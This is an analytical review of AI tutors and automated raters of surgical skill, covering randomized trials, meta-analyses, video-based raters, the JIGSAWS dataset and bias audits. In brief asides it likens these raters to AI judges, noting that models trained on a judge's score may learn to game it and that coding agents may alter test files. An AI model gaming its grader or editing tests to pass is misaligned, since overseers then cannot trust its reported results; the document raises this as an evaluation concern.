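The formula expresses each measure as the number of standard deviations above or below the average of all 50 people. A positive total means "skilled" and a negative one means "novice". The researchers tested the formula on each person after fitting it to the other 49, and it classified 92% of people correctly. It mistook four novices for skilled operators but no skilled operators for novices. The 92% may be too high, because an algorithm choosing from 270 candidate measures has many chances to find four that happen to work for these 50 people.

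Because the formula is a sum, a very good result on one measure can make up for bad ones elsewhere. Take a student who keeps the instruments two standard deviations closer together than average, but presses two standard deviations harder and causes two standard deviations more bleeding:

1.49 × 2 − 0.60 × 2 − 0.51 × 2 = 0.76

Without its constant, the formula classifies this student as skilled. Mirchi and colleagues knew about the problem and made the tutor check each measure separately. Students must pass on force and bleeding before they move on to acceleration and tip distance. The algorithm gave tip distance the most weight, but the neurosurgeons the researchers consulted wanted safety taught first.

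All four weights are negative, so the tutor always rewards lower values. None of the measures records how much tumour the student has removed. A student who held both instruments still and close together would score well on all four and leave the whole tumour in place. The algorithm picked the measures only because experts and novices differed on them, which is weak evidence that they matter to patients. Mirchi and colleagues ask whether such a tutor might teach people to "cheat" the algorithm, and the same worry applies equally to AI models trained on a judge's score.

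### Two graders disagree about the teaching

Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, randomly assigned 70 medical students to the software tutor, a human instructor or no feedback. Each student removed five practice tumours, with five minutes for feedback between attempts, and then performed a longer, more realistic operation. The instructors, two senior neurosurgery residents, rated each attempt on OSATS and gave advice from a prepared list. They watched remotely because of the pandemic and did not know which measures the software used.

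The researchers graded performances with the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), a neural network from the same laboratory. ICEMS rates a performance every 0.2 seconds from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). Human experts also scored videos of the realistic operation on a seven-point version of OSATS, without knowing how each student had trained.

| | Software tutor | Remote instructor | No feedback |
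|---|---|---|---|
| ICEMS, first practice tumour | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.53 |
| ICEMS, fifth practice tumour | 0.14 | −0.62 | −0.56 |
| Experts' OSATS rating, realistic operation | 4.63 | 4.40 | 3.86 |

The ICEMS scores showed no benefit from human instruction. Experts, however, rated the instructors' students about as highly as the AI-tutored students and, on respect for tissue, economy of movement and instrument handling, higher than students who received no feedback. None of the differences in the overall OSATS rating was statistically significant.

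The choice of grader explains some of the disagreement. The tutor taught four of the 16 measures that feed ICEMS, while the instructors taught all six OSATS categories. Fazlollahi and colleagues acknowledge that using either grader alone could favour one group. In the tutor's favour, its students also matched the others on the instructors' test, and eight measures it hadn't taught improved too. However, bleeding rates did not differ significantly between the three groups, and bleeding is probably the closest to patient harm of the four things the tutor taught.

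### What changed without being taught

The same laboratory later reanalysed the recordings of the 23 tutored students and the 23 who had no feedback. In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) compared the students' first and fifth practice tumours on 180 measures, using 14 neurosurgeons to define the expert level. On 52 measures outside the curriculum, only the tutored students changed significantly.

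The table shows how far the tutored group finished below the untutored group on each measure. Each gap is divided by the neurosurgeons' average to put the measures on a common scale.

| Measure | Gap, as a share of the experts' average | Where the tutored students ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue removed per unit of time | 76% | At the expert level |
| Greatest distance between instruments | 97% | At the expert level |
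| Change in forceps force | 46% | Below the expert level |
| Speed of the dominant hand | 48% | Below the expert level |
| Acceleration of the dominant hand | 35% | Below the expert level |
| Tumour removed per unit of time | 32% | Below the expert level |

The tutored students damaged less healthy tissue, but they also moved far more slowly than surgeons do and removed less tumour. Untutored students removed tumour faster with practice, though they also damaged more healthy tissue, while the tutored students showed no significant gain in speed. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the patient, since tumour left behind may grow back and damaged healthy brain does not. Fazlollahi and colleagues say that experts need to weigh such drawbacks before anyone adopts a tutor.

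The tutor told students to control the acceleration of the non-dominant hand and keep the instruments together, but nothing in the curriculum mentioned slowing the dominant hand. Fazlollahi and colleagues suggest that concentrating on one hand may affect how the brain controls both. A simpler possible explanation is that two instruments can stay close together only if the faster hand slows to match the other. The students also watched videos of skilled operators, which might explain why they did less damage but not why their speed moved away from the experts' speed.

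Fazlollahi and colleagues got the figure of 52 by taking the 62 measures on which the tutored group changed significantly and subtracting ten on which the untutored students also changed significantly. They did not correct for testing 180 measures, so about nine (5% of 180) would have come out significant even if nothing had changed, but 62 is too many for chance to explain.

That subtraction is the weak step, because a significant change in one group and a nonsignificant change in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Suppose practice alone improves some measure equally in both groups, and a test on 23 students has a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. A quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), the change will be significant only among the tutored students and will be wrongly attributed to the tutor. Some of the 52 changes probably arose this way.

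Fazlollahi and colleagues soundly compared the two groups directly for the measures in the table. Because the students had been randomly assigned, those comparisons are good evidence of what tutoring caused. Tutored students moved their hands and removed tumour more slowly, and both differences remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 180 tests. The corrected P values, calculated from the confidence intervals, are about 0.03 for tumour removal and 0.16 for damage to healthy tissue. The correction is very strict when measures overlap as much as these do, and damage to healthy brain was an obvious measure to check, so the benefit may well be real. But the evidence that tutoring slowed students down is stronger than the evidence that it made them safer.

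### Why experts gave slow students higher marks

In the 2022 trial, the blinded experts rated the tutored students 1.35 points higher than the untutored ones for economy of movement (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 2.31). Fazlollahi and colleagues point out that this is odd, given that the tutored students moved their hands more slowly and removed tumour at a lower rate.

The experts watched the 13-minute realistic operation, while the 2023 analysis used the five-minute practice tumours. Students may have moved differently in the two, so the findings may conflict less than they seem to. If students moved in much the same way in both, the conflict has two plausible explanations.

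The experts may have rewarded a careful style. Slow, steady instruments that stay close together suggest control, however much tumour is removed. Raters in Michigan, by contrast, had given fast surgeons higher marks. The difference may be that raters expect speed from a specialist and caution from a student. In a later report on a similar trial, some of the same researchers concede that trainees can handle their instruments correctly without removing enough tumour, and that both ICEMS and OSATS focus more on handling than on the result.

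Or the experts may have seen something that the separate measures miss. OSATS asks whether the surgeon wastes moves, which is a different question from how fast the hand travels. Suppose one student moves the aspirator 400 centimetres and removes 10 units of tumour, while another moves it 200 centimetres and removes 7 units:

first student: 400 / 10 = 40 centimetres per unit

second student: 200 / 7 ≈ 29 centimetres per unit

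The second student is slower and gets less done but wastes less movement. An expert who gave that student a higher mark for economy would be right. Fazlollahi and colleagues lean towards this explanation and describe the conflict as a limit of judging expertise one measure at a time.

The second explanation seems better for the economy mark, because it reads the item literally. The suspicion that experts were rewarding style applies more to the overall impression, on which they also gave the tutored students higher marks. Tidy handling does not make up for leaving more tumour behind. Using its existing recordings, the laboratory could test both ideas by calculating the distance travelled per unit of tumour in the realistic operations and checking whether the experts' marks follow that ratio or just slowness.

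### Teachers who know the criteria

Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, gave the human instructors a fairer chance. They randomly assigned 97 students to receive spoken corrections from ICEMS during the operation, instruction from a resident standing beside them, or feedback only after each attempt. The residents could explain strategy and take the instruments to demonstrate, but did not know which measures ICEMS used.

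On the fifth practice tumour, students taught by ICEMS scored 0.33 higher on ICEMS than those taught by a resident. On the realistic operation, which both groups did without help, the gap shrank to 0.03. Blinded experts also rated the two groups similarly, at 4.30 and 4.11. Most of the ICEMS group's lead therefore disappeared once the feedback stopped and the task changed, although a larger trial might have found some lasting difference.

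The human teaching had a weakness. As training went on, students taught by a resident pressed harder with the forceps and put healthy tissue at more risk. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that the residents couldn't see how much force a student was using. A simulator measures force directly, which is a good reason to include such measurements in training.

The expert marks in this trial deserve less weight than they usually get. The two raters' scores correlated at only 0.26, and their agreement was no better than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.02). The average of their scores correlated with ICEMS at 0.22, which means the two measures share about 5% of their variance. Yilmaz and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the expert and ICEMS scores might be interchangeable. The correlation is too weak to support this, even after allowing for noise in the ratings. If a single rater's reliability is 0.26,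 the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.41 for the average of two, and correcting for that raises the correlation only to about 0.35.

In *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025) then let human teachers see the errors that ICEMS detected. They analysed 87 students in three groups. The first group heard the software's corrections, and the second heard a resident read out the same words. In the third group, a resident saw the same alerts but could give advice in any form.

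The students given free-form advice did best. On the fifth practice tumour they scored 0.26 higher than the students taught by the software, and on the realistic operation they scored 0.20 higher (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34). Students taught by residents who only read out the script also scored 0.23 higher than the software's students on the fifth tumour, so having a person present seems to have helped. But the groups did not differ significantly on a sixth practice tumour, where no one received feedback.

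One resident gave all the free-form advice and two others read the script, so the results may partly reflect who was teaching. ICEMS also both supplied the alerts and graded the students. In the two earlier trials, human teachers who didn't know its criteria did no better than the software, and sometimes worse. Human teachers who had access to the criteria did better than the software. This suggests the earlier trials measured knowledge of the grading criteria as well as quality of teaching. A fairer comparison would grade students on a measure that neither the human teachers nor the software had access to, such as how much tumour and healthy tissue remained at the end.

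### Pooling the trials

Hanna and colleagues pooled four studies of AI tutoring, three of them from the McGill laboratory, with 268 participants in total. Experts' OSATS ratings were 0.20 points higher after AI tutoring (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39). But about 80% of the weight in this estimate came from a study of suturing in Taiwan that Hanna and colleagues judged to have a high risk of bias. Removing any one of the three studies behind the estimate made it nonsignificant. Hanna and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low and doubt that a difference of 0.20 matters in practice.

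Hanna and colleagues found that AI tutoring had an average advantage of 0.25 in ICEMS scores, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.76. The trials' results varied so much that this average has little meaning, and without the 2022 trial the difference was zero. Part of the variation may come from how Hanna and colleagues combined the results. For the 2022 trial, they used the gap of 0.76 measured on the last practice tumour. But they describe the gap in the trial by Yilmaz and colleagues as negligible, which is true only of the realistic operation.

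Their participant numbers show a more basic problem. The "expert instruction" group they took from the trial by Giglio and colleagues has 29 students, the same number as the group in which residents read out the software's words. Comparing that group with the students taught directly by the software tests whether a human voice helps, but gives little evidence about whether AI tutoring works as well as expert teaching.

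*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) used the same group in its meta-analysis of three trials with 281 students, and also found no significant difference in technical performance. One of the trials, by Sun and Liu, did not come from McGill, and its human-taught students had slightly higher OSATS scores, 4.20 against 3.90. Shah and colleagues stress that with so few trials, a nonsignificant difference is not evidence that software and human teachers are equally good. All the students in both meta-analyses trained on simulators or artificial skin, so neither analysis could measure complications in patients.

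## How automated raters are built and how well they match human scores

An automated rater is software that rates skill from video or instrument motion. ICEMS, which graded students in the Montreal trials, is one example. Engineers build a rater by collecting recordings that people have labelled and adjusting the software until its output matches the labels.

Automated raters are usually trained on scores from one or more surgeons, so they learn to predict the scores those surgeons would give. If the surgeons give higher scores for fluid hand movements that make no difference to patients, an accurate automated rater will too. Close agreement with human scores shows that the software can reproduce them, but adds no evidence that the scores matter to patients.

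Noise in the labels also limits how accurate any software can appear. Suppose surgeons sort videos into high and low skill and put 10% in the wrong group. Software that judged every video correctly would match only 90% of the labels. Software that matched 97% would have to reproduce some of the raters' mistakes, for example by recognising a surgeon whom they tend to overrate. With numerical scores, noise similarly limits how closely even perfectly accurate software can correlate with the raters, an effect called attenuation.

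### Detecting instruments and measuring their motion

Some automated raters work from measurements that engineers chose in advance. Wan, Peven and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill*, describe an influential early design by Lavanchy and colleagues for gallbladder removal, which works in three stages:

1. A neural network draws a box around each instrument in each video frame, and a tracking algorithm links the boxes into paths.
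2. The program calculates features of those paths that describe how the instruments moved.
3. A linear regression combines the features and classifies the surgeon's skill as good or poor.

In *The Collection of a Real-World, Large-Scale Dataset for Automated Skill Evaluation*, Tanin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the pipeline classified 87% of performances correctly.

Surgical robots record motion directly, so software for robotic surgery can skip the detection stage. In *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026) reduced the robot's recordings to six numbers at each moment: the distance between the hands, how fast that distance was changing, and how fast each hand was moving and rotating.

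With a design like this, a surgeon can see which measurement lowered the score, but the software can use only what the engineers chose to measure. Hu and colleagues show a video frame in which a trainee pulls out a needle and visibly tears the practice tissue. The tear should lower the mark for respect for tissue, but the six numbers don't record it. Of the seven models they compared, the two that used only motion data matched the human scores worst.

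### Networks trained on the video itself

Other automated raters learn directly from the video which features predict the label. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* (Kiyasseh, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes one example, SAIS (surgical AI system), which was trained on prostate operations at the University of Southern California (USC). SAIS rates the individual stitches that join the bladder to the urethra. It gives separate ratings for needle handling (getting the needle into position) and needle driving (pushing it through tissue). Each video sample lasts 10 to 30 seconds.

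SAIS processes a sample as follows:

1. It takes every tenth frame. It also takes maps of optical flow, which show how each part of the picture moved over half a second.
2. A vision transformer, a type of neural network, turns each frame and each flow map into a list of 384 numbers.
3. A second transformer relates every frame to every other frame, gives some of them more weight than others (a mechanism called attention), and summarises the sequence as a single list of numbers. It does the same for the flow maps, and SAIS adds the two summaries together.
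4. SAIS compares the result with two learned reference points, or prototypes, one for low skill and one for high skill. The closer prototype determines the rating.

Similarity to a prototype runs from −1 to 1. If a stitch has a similarity of 0.8 to the high-skill prototype and 0.2 to the low-skill one, SAIS calculates:

probability of high skill = e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.65

During training, the software adjusts its parameters to move each stitch closer to the prototype for its own label and further from the other. The researchers took SAIS's first transformer from earlier work on ordinary photographs and left it unchanged, so only the later stages learned from surgery, and the system is not strictly trained end to end.

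The labels are unusually concrete. Raters marked needle handling as low-skill if the surgeon had to keep adjusting the grip on the needle, and needle driving as low-skill if the needle's path was jerky or needed correcting. They practised until their reliability exceeded 0.8. When raters still disagreed about a stitch, the researchers used the lowest score, assuming that a rater who marked a surgeon down had seen a real fault.

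That rule makes the labels harsher than a typical rater. If two raters each wrongly mark 10% of good stitches as poor, and their mistakes are independent, the label will be wrong for 19% of good stitches (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). With three such raters, it will be wrong for 27%. SAIS is therefore trained to match the strictest rating of each stitch.

Kiyasseh and colleagues report their results as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the software ranks a randomly chosen high-skill sample above a randomly chosen low-skill one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

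| Hospital | Needle handling | Needle driving |
|---|---|---|
| USC | 0.849 | 0.821 |
| St. Antonius Hospital, Germany | 0.880 | 0.821 |
| Houston Methodist Hospital | 0.804 | 0.719 |

An older kind of video network called I3D, which the researchers trained on the same USC data, reached only 0.681 and 0.630 there. The USC test used new videos, but some of them may have come from surgeons who were also in the training data. The surgeons at the other two hospitals were all new to the system. Because SAIS did as well in Germany as at USC, it probably wasn't relying much on recognising individual surgeons. (Kiyasseh and colleagues also looked at bias and patients' recovery, which are separate questions from how well SAIS matches its raters.)

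The attention weights show which frames influenced a rating most. In one stitch that SAIS correctly rated as low-skill needle handling, the frames with the most weight showed both robotic arms holding the needle, as happens when a surgeon changes grip. This example is encouraging, but the researchers chose it from among the correct ratings.

A network's attention can also fall on irrelevant parts of the picture. Wan and colleagues show a network for cataract surgery that gave high weight to the bottom left corner when no instrument was in view. They trained other versions to focus on the tips of the instruments. This made little difference to the AUC on the original videos, where the best model reached 0.88, but it improved results on a separate set of videos. A network that relies on irrelevant parts of the picture can perform well on familiar videos but worse when the camera or hospital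 changes.

### Scoring against a written rubric

The software described so far can produce only the kind of score it was trained on. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, could in principle score a video against any written rubric. *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction* (Cheng, Abdul-Muhsin and colleagues, November 2026) presents one such design.

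For each OSATS item, the model converts the written descriptions of scores 1, 3 and 5 into points in a 768-dimensional space and joins them in order with straight lines to form a path. It then predicts a point for the video in the same space, and the nearest place on the path determines the score. For example, a video whose point is nearest the midpoint between 3 and 5 scores 4.

In training, the raters' scores set the target position for each video. If three raters give 4, 4 and 5, each 4 counts as half a 3 and half a 5. The target is therefore two thirds of the way from 3 to 5, at the raters' average score of 4.33.

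Cheng and colleagues trained and tested the model on AIxSuture, a public set of 314 five-minute videos of 157 medical students suturing. Three raters had scored each video on eight OSATS items. The researchers did not split any student's videos between training and testing, so the test students were new to the model. They measured how often the model put a video in the correct skill group, out of three groups defined by total OSATS score.

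| Model | Videos in the right skill group | Correlation with total OSATS score | Average error per item, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric model, best version | 84.8% | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Plain regression, same video encoder | 76.8% | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| I3D | 74.6% | Not reported | Not reported |

The test set had only 46 videos, so 84.8% means 39 correct, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 92%. The plain regression, which predicts the numbers without using the written descriptions, made slightly smaller errors on individual items. The evidence that the descriptions improve scoring is therefore mixed.

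This model uses general-purpose video and text encoders that the researchers trained further on surgical scores. General-purpose models without such training do much worse. In *How to "train" a surgeon?* (November 2026), Zhang, Han and colleagues gave 17 vision-language models images from gallbladder operations and asked them to rate skill on items from GOALS, the scale for keyhole surgery. Three of the models had medical training, but none had been trained on these ratings.

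Qwen3-VL-32B agreed best with human raters, with a kappa of 0.143, but its scores were wrong by 0.81 points on average. Most human ratings were near the middle of the scale, so always giving the most common score would have produced an average error of 0.63. No model had a lower error. InternVL2.5-26B came closest, with an error of 0.64, but its kappa was zero, so it was no better than chance at telling good performances from bad ones.

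The same study shows that accuracy can be misleading. When the models judged whether surgeons had achieved the critical view of safety, InternVL2.5-8B kept giving the most common score for each criterion. This made it 71.2% accurate, but its kappa was again zero. GPT-4o-mini was 15.6% accurate and often rated criteria as met when human raters had scored them low.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models two tools, one that outlines objects in an image and one that searches a library of surgical textbooks, guidelines and videos. They tested five models with and without these tools on a harder set of cases. With the tools, agreement on skill rose for two models and fell for three.

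These results probably understate what general-purpose AI could do by late 2026. The only proprietary models in the study were GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were much weaker than the strongest models available by then. The study also gave the models representative images, which leave out much of the movement a surgeon would judge.

### JIGSAWS and the problem of unseen surgeons

Many of the published accuracy figures for automated raters come from one small dataset called JIGSAWS (JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set). It contains video and motion recordings of eight surgeons using a da Vinci surgical robot on a bench. They performed suturing, knot tying and needle passing about five times each, which produced 103 usable trials. The tasks involved no patient, so the recordings show no bleeding or difficult anatomy.

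JIGSAWS comes with two standard ways to test software. In the first, researchers hold out one trial from every surgeon for testing and train on the rest, so the training data includes other trials by the same surgeons. In the second, they train on seven of the eight surgeons and test on the eighth, repeating this for each surgeon.

In *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment*, Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on 12 configurations of their software, which classified surgeons as novice, intermediate or expert.

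| Task | Surgeons already in the training data, all configurations | New surgeon, best configuration | New surgeon, weakest configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | 100% | 96.2% | 75% |
| Needle passing | 100% | 97.2% | 75% |
| Knot tying | 100% | 97.3% | About 75% |

All 12 configurations were perfect on familiar surgeons, but some got a quarter of the answers wrong for new ones. Rezaei and colleagues convincingly attribute this gap to the labels in JIGSAWS, which give each surgeon one experience level for all of their trials. Software can therefore pass the test on familiar surgeons without measuring skill, by recognising each surgeon from habits such as tempo and looking up the level it learned for that person.

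Software that predicts OSATS scores, which can vary from trial to trial, also does worse on new surgeons. Hu and colleagues found that, for suturing, all their models that used video had correlations above 0.8 with human scores when the surgeons were in the training data. For new surgeons, they reported only that the correlations were above 0.6. They cite an earlier video model by Guo and colleagues whose correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.75. *Machine Learning Approach for Skill Evaluation in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* had already reported in 2016 that accuracy dropped by 16% for new surgeons.

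Testing the software on a new surgeon is a weak test when there are only eight surgeons, although *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021) calls it the gold standard. The lower scores that Rezaei and colleagues report are mostly 75% and 87.5%, which are six eighths and seven eighths. This suggests that the software usually got all of a surgeon's trials right or all of them wrong, so the test effectively has eight data points. Even if software classified all eight surgeons correctly, its true success rate on new surgeons might be as low as 63%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

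Funke, Mees and colleagues (2019), in *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks*, argued that JIGSAWS is too small for this test to mean much. Only two of its eight surgeons are experts, and two are intermediates. When researchers hold out one expert, the software has only the other to learn expertise from, so its failures may reflect a shortage of examples rather than a bad design. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the easier test informative.

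Scores on the harder test may also be too high. Kiyasseh and colleagues warn that researchers often tune their software to improve the same score they later report. With only eight surgeons in the data, a few rounds of tuning could raise that score considerably.

The better solution is to record more people. The AIxSuture dataset includes 157 students, and Tanin and colleagues have collected 365 videos of nurses changing the dressing on a central line, a tube into a large vein. Researchers should also test AI judges on agents absent from the training data, because a judge trained on scored trajectories from a few coding agents might learn to recognise each agent's writing style.

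### Experience and speed as substitutes for skill

The experience levels in JIGSAWS are based on how many hours of robotic surgery each participant reported. A participant's label stays the same even if a novice improves over five attempts or an expert performs one clumsily. Software that predicts these labels perfectly has therefore learned to estimate experience rather than the quality of each attempt.

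Automated raters can be much worse at predicting scores than at sorting performances into groups. *Deep Neural Networks for the Assessment of Surgical Skills* (2021), a systematic review, describes a study by Kowalewski and colleagues in which a network sorted performances into two groups with 70% accuracy. When they trained a network to predict OSATS scores, it explained only about 3% of the variation.

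The OSATS scores in JIGSAWS are better labels because a surgeon scored each trial separately. But the same cardiac surgeon scored them all, so software trained on them learns that person's preferences. Those preferences don't seem eccentric. In *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing* (Sirajudeen, Boal and colleagues, 2024), two other raters scored ten of the videos, and their scores correlated with the original ones at 0.81 and 0.87.

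Speed is another possible shortcut. Cheng and colleagues ranked the JIGSAWS trials by duration alone, shortest first, and compared the ranking with the human scores. They also tested their rubric model and a simpler model that matches videos directly to descriptions. They had trained both on only two AIxSuture items, neither of which appears in the JIGSAWS rubric.

| Method | Correlation with total score, suturing | Correlation with total score, knot tying |
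|---|---|---|
| Duration of the trial | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Rubric model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Direct matching to descriptions | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Completion time alone predicted the human scores better than either model on both tasks. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had never trained on JIGSAWS and received the same number of clips from every trial, which gave them no direct information about duration. Still, it shows that a model can accept a new rubric without being able to apply it well. The rubric model did at least respond to the relevant parts of the image, as the areas that influenced its scores overlapped with the instruments and thread more than twice as much as the simpler model's did.

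For suturing, Hu and colleagues report correlations above 0.6 for new surgeons, which suggests that software trained on JIGSAWS video can extract much more than duration. For knot tying, a correlation of 0.7 would be no better than what timing the task alone achieves, so readers learn little from a paper that reports such a figure without this comparison.

Some automated raters use duration deliberately. *Towards Unified Surgical Skill Assessment* (2021) uses completion time as a simple indicator of skill in its model for JIGSAWS. Rezaei and colleagues also built a version of their software for one step of cataract surgery. It sorted videos into two skill groups with 89.2% accuracy, and one of its inputs is the video's length, measured in 300-frame clips. The videos ranged from 3 to 92 clips, so length may account for part of that accuracy.

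How long a procedure takes partly reflects the surgeon's skill, but a rater that relies on duration would also penalise surgeons for difficult cases. Raters can't rely on duration in the AIxSuture dataset because all its videos last five minutes. Researchers testing an AI judge can check for a similar reliance on length by measuring how well the number of steps in a trajectory predicts the judge's score.

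### SurgSkill-Bench

*SurgSkill-Bench* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 214 one-minute clips from simulated surgical training. At least two experts scored each clip on six OSATS items and wrote comments. An automated rater has to predict the experts' average score for each item.

Dang and colleagues compared several existing video and image encoders, leaving each one unchanged and training a small network on top of it. They fed the encoder 16 frames from each clip, either evenly spaced or selected from key frames, where the picture had changed noticeably since the last key frame. The AUC here measures how well the software separates scores above the median from the rest.

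| Encoder | Average error in points: even spacing | Average error in points: key frames | AUC: even spacing | AUC: key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (general video) | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| VideoMAE (general video) | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| DINOv3 (general images) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Surgical encoder (over 840 hours of surgery) | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

With key frames, the two general-purpose video encoders did better than the one trained on surgery. A general-purpose model can evidently be a good starting point for an automated rater, even though the chat-style models Zhang and colleagues tested were poor raters without further training.

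But an average error of 0.15 points is suspiciously small. Suppose each expert's score contains random error with a standard deviation of half a point. The average of two experts' scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.35, and even software that judged skill perfectly would differ from that average by about 0.28 points on average. An error of 0.15 would require the experts to agree far more closely than surgeons usually do. Dang and colleagues have not yet analysed how closely the experts agreed.

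Another explanation is that the software recognised people or recording sessions. The researchers never split a clip between the training and test data, but they lack complete records of who performed in which clip, so the same trainee could appear in both. They acknowledge that the results therefore don't show how the software would do with new participants. Given the experience with JIGSAWS, this is a major limitation.

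Dang and colleagues also tried giving the software the experts' comments. The best average error fell slightly, to 0.13, and the best AUC rose to 0.88. The same experts wrote the comments and gave the scores, so a remark about rough handling partly reveals the score for respect for tissue. The researchers rightly report these results separately from those based on video alone.

### Recognising actions and detecting errors

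A surgeon can't tell from an overall score what went wrong. Software can instead identify what the surgeon is doing at each moment and then look for signs of difficulty. In *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise ten basic actions, such as clipping, dissection and needle grasping, using 11,915 video clips from operations on six parts of the body.

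The model recognised each of the ten actions with an AUC above 0.9. On operations absent from its training data, it averaged 0.88 for lung surgery in China and 0.91 for liver surgery in Singapore. These are good results for recognising actions, which is easier than judging how well someone performs them.

To get from actions to skill, Xu and colleagues used the model's output to count repeated attempts and measure idle time in a public set of prostate operations. They illustrate the method with one surgeon at each of three levels of seniority:

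| Surgeon | Duration | Share of time idle |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced consultant | 2 min 7 s | 28% |
| Early consultant | 5 min 5 s | 45% |
| Junior registrar | 9 min 22 s | 60% |

The early consultant made three repeated attempts and the experienced consultant made none. A trainee could learn from this, because most of the junior registrar's extra time was idle. But the whole comparison includes only three videos by junior registrars, and it uses seniority as a proxy for skill. Sirajudeen and colleagues studied operations from the same public collection and found no significant difference between seniority groups in OSATS scores (P = 0.207) or error counts (P = 0.691). They also had few operations by juniors, so they could have missed a real difference.

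Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, the recent actions in an operation and asked it to predict the next one, not to rate skill. In gallbladder removal, its first choice was right 34% of the time, and the right answer was among its top three 71% of the time.

Sirajudeen and colleagues trained software to detect errors directly and to predict overall skill scores for the same operations, so their study allows a comparison of the two approaches. They used 54 videos of eight surgeons suturing during robotic prostate removal. Raters scored each video on OSATS and on M-GEARS, a version of the GEARS scale for robotic surgery, and marked the start and end of every error. They logged 2,507 errors in 266 minutes of video. This took one rater about 100 hours, or about 23 minutes of work for each minute of video.

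The software's OSATS predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the human scores. For M-GEARS, the correlation is 0.36 in the paper's text but 0.26 in its table. The test set had only about 11 videos, so the 95% confidence interval for the OSATS correlation is wide, from roughly −0.30 to 0.79.

Sirajudeen and colleagues also describe the OSATS predictions as 82% accurate. They got this figure by converting the average error of 2.15 points to a percentage, apparently of a 12-point range, and subtracting it from 100%. If the scores for all 54 videos covered that range and followed a bell curve, always guessing the average score would produce an average error of about 2.1 points, so the software may have done no better than that. Most of the surgeons were highly skilled, which left little variation for the software to predict.

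The researchers trained five networks to classify each video frame as normal or part of an error. The best AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for a network that processed each frame on its own. This is better than guessing, but a surgeon who relied on the best network would get many false alarms and miss many errors.

Error detection has practical advantages. The 54 videos provide only 54 overall scores to learn from, but thousands of marked errors. When the software flags an error, a surgeon can easily check it by going to that moment in the video. Similarly, a judge that flags the step where a coding agent changed the test file is more useful to the agent's owner than one that gives the whole trajectory 4 out of 10.

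Error counts and skill scores also measure partly different things. Videos with higher OSATS scores had fewer errors, but the correlation was only −0.44, so the two measures share about a fifth of their variance. An error count doesn't necessarily measure harm, either. Tissue damage and excessive force made up only 7% of the errors in these videos, while poor control of the instruments made up 27%. The count depends on how strict the definition of an error is. These raters logged an average of 46 errors in about five minutes of suturing, whereas an earlier study that the researchers cite had a median of five in a whole operation.

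The two best networks detected long errors more reliably than short ones, which they tended to miss. This is a serious weakness, because a surgeon can tear tissue in a moment, while a needle that stays out of view for much longer may do no damage.

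## Audits of automated raters: bias, transfer between hospitals and patient outcomes

An automated rater can match human scores well on average and still be wrong more often about some surgeons than others. If a hospital used it to decide who may operate, underrating surgeons would hold back good ones, and overrating them would put patients at risk. In *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (2023), Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues looked for both errors in SAIS, the software that rates single stitches in prostate operations as high-skill or low-skill.

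### Underskilling and overskilling

Underskilling occurs when the software rates a stitch as low-skill but human raters labelled it high-skill. Overskilling is the opposite error. Either one becomes a bias when it affects one group of surgeons more than another.

To detect underskilling bias, the researchers calculated the share of low-skill ratings that were correct in each group (the negative predictive value). To detect overskilling bias, they calculated the same share for high-skill ratings (the positive predictive value).

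Suppose software rates 100 stitches by novices and 100 by experts, and correctly rates 80% of the good stitches and 80% of the poor ones in both groups. Suppose also that 65 of the novices' stitches and 45 of the experts' are poor, the proportions Kiyasseh and colleagues report for their own data.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Poor stitches rated low | 52 | 36 |
| Good stitches rated low (underskilling) | 7 | 11 |
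| Good stitches rated high | 28 | 44 |
| Poor stitches rated high (overskilling) | 13 | 9 |
| Share of low verdicts that are right | 52/59 = 0.88 | 36/47 = 0.77 |
| Share of high verdicts that are right | 28/41 = 0.68 | 44/53 = 0.83 |

A low rating of an expert's stitch is about twice as likely to be wrong as a low rating of a novice's. The audit defines this as an underskilling bias against experts. The software is equally accurate for both groups, and the gap appears only because experts make fewer poor stitches, so a larger share of their low ratings fall on good ones.

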